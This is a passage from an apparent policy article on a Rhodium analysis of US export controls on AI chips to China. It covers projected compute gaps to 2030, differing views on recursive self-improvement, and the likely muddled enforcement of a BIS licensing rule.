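By 2030 the gap depends as much on Chinese factories as on American enforcement. If Huawei and its suppliers expand slowly, strict enforcement widens the gap from 5 under the commercial policy to 17. If they expand quickly, it widens the gap only from 3 to 5. Limits on renting would therefore achieve the most if the separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory also held.

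People also disagree about how much a wider gap would matter. Rhodium connects this question to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power before that process speeds up. They also argue that American companies can risk slowing down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as a normal stage of development and think tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner.

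Rhodium thinks a muddle is more likely than either of its two policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. In that case Chinese companies would keep some access to American chips, while Beijing continued to build an industry that could do without them. The licences that BIS grants or refuses to existing data centres by 17 February 2027 will be the first firm evidence of how strictly it means to apply the rule.
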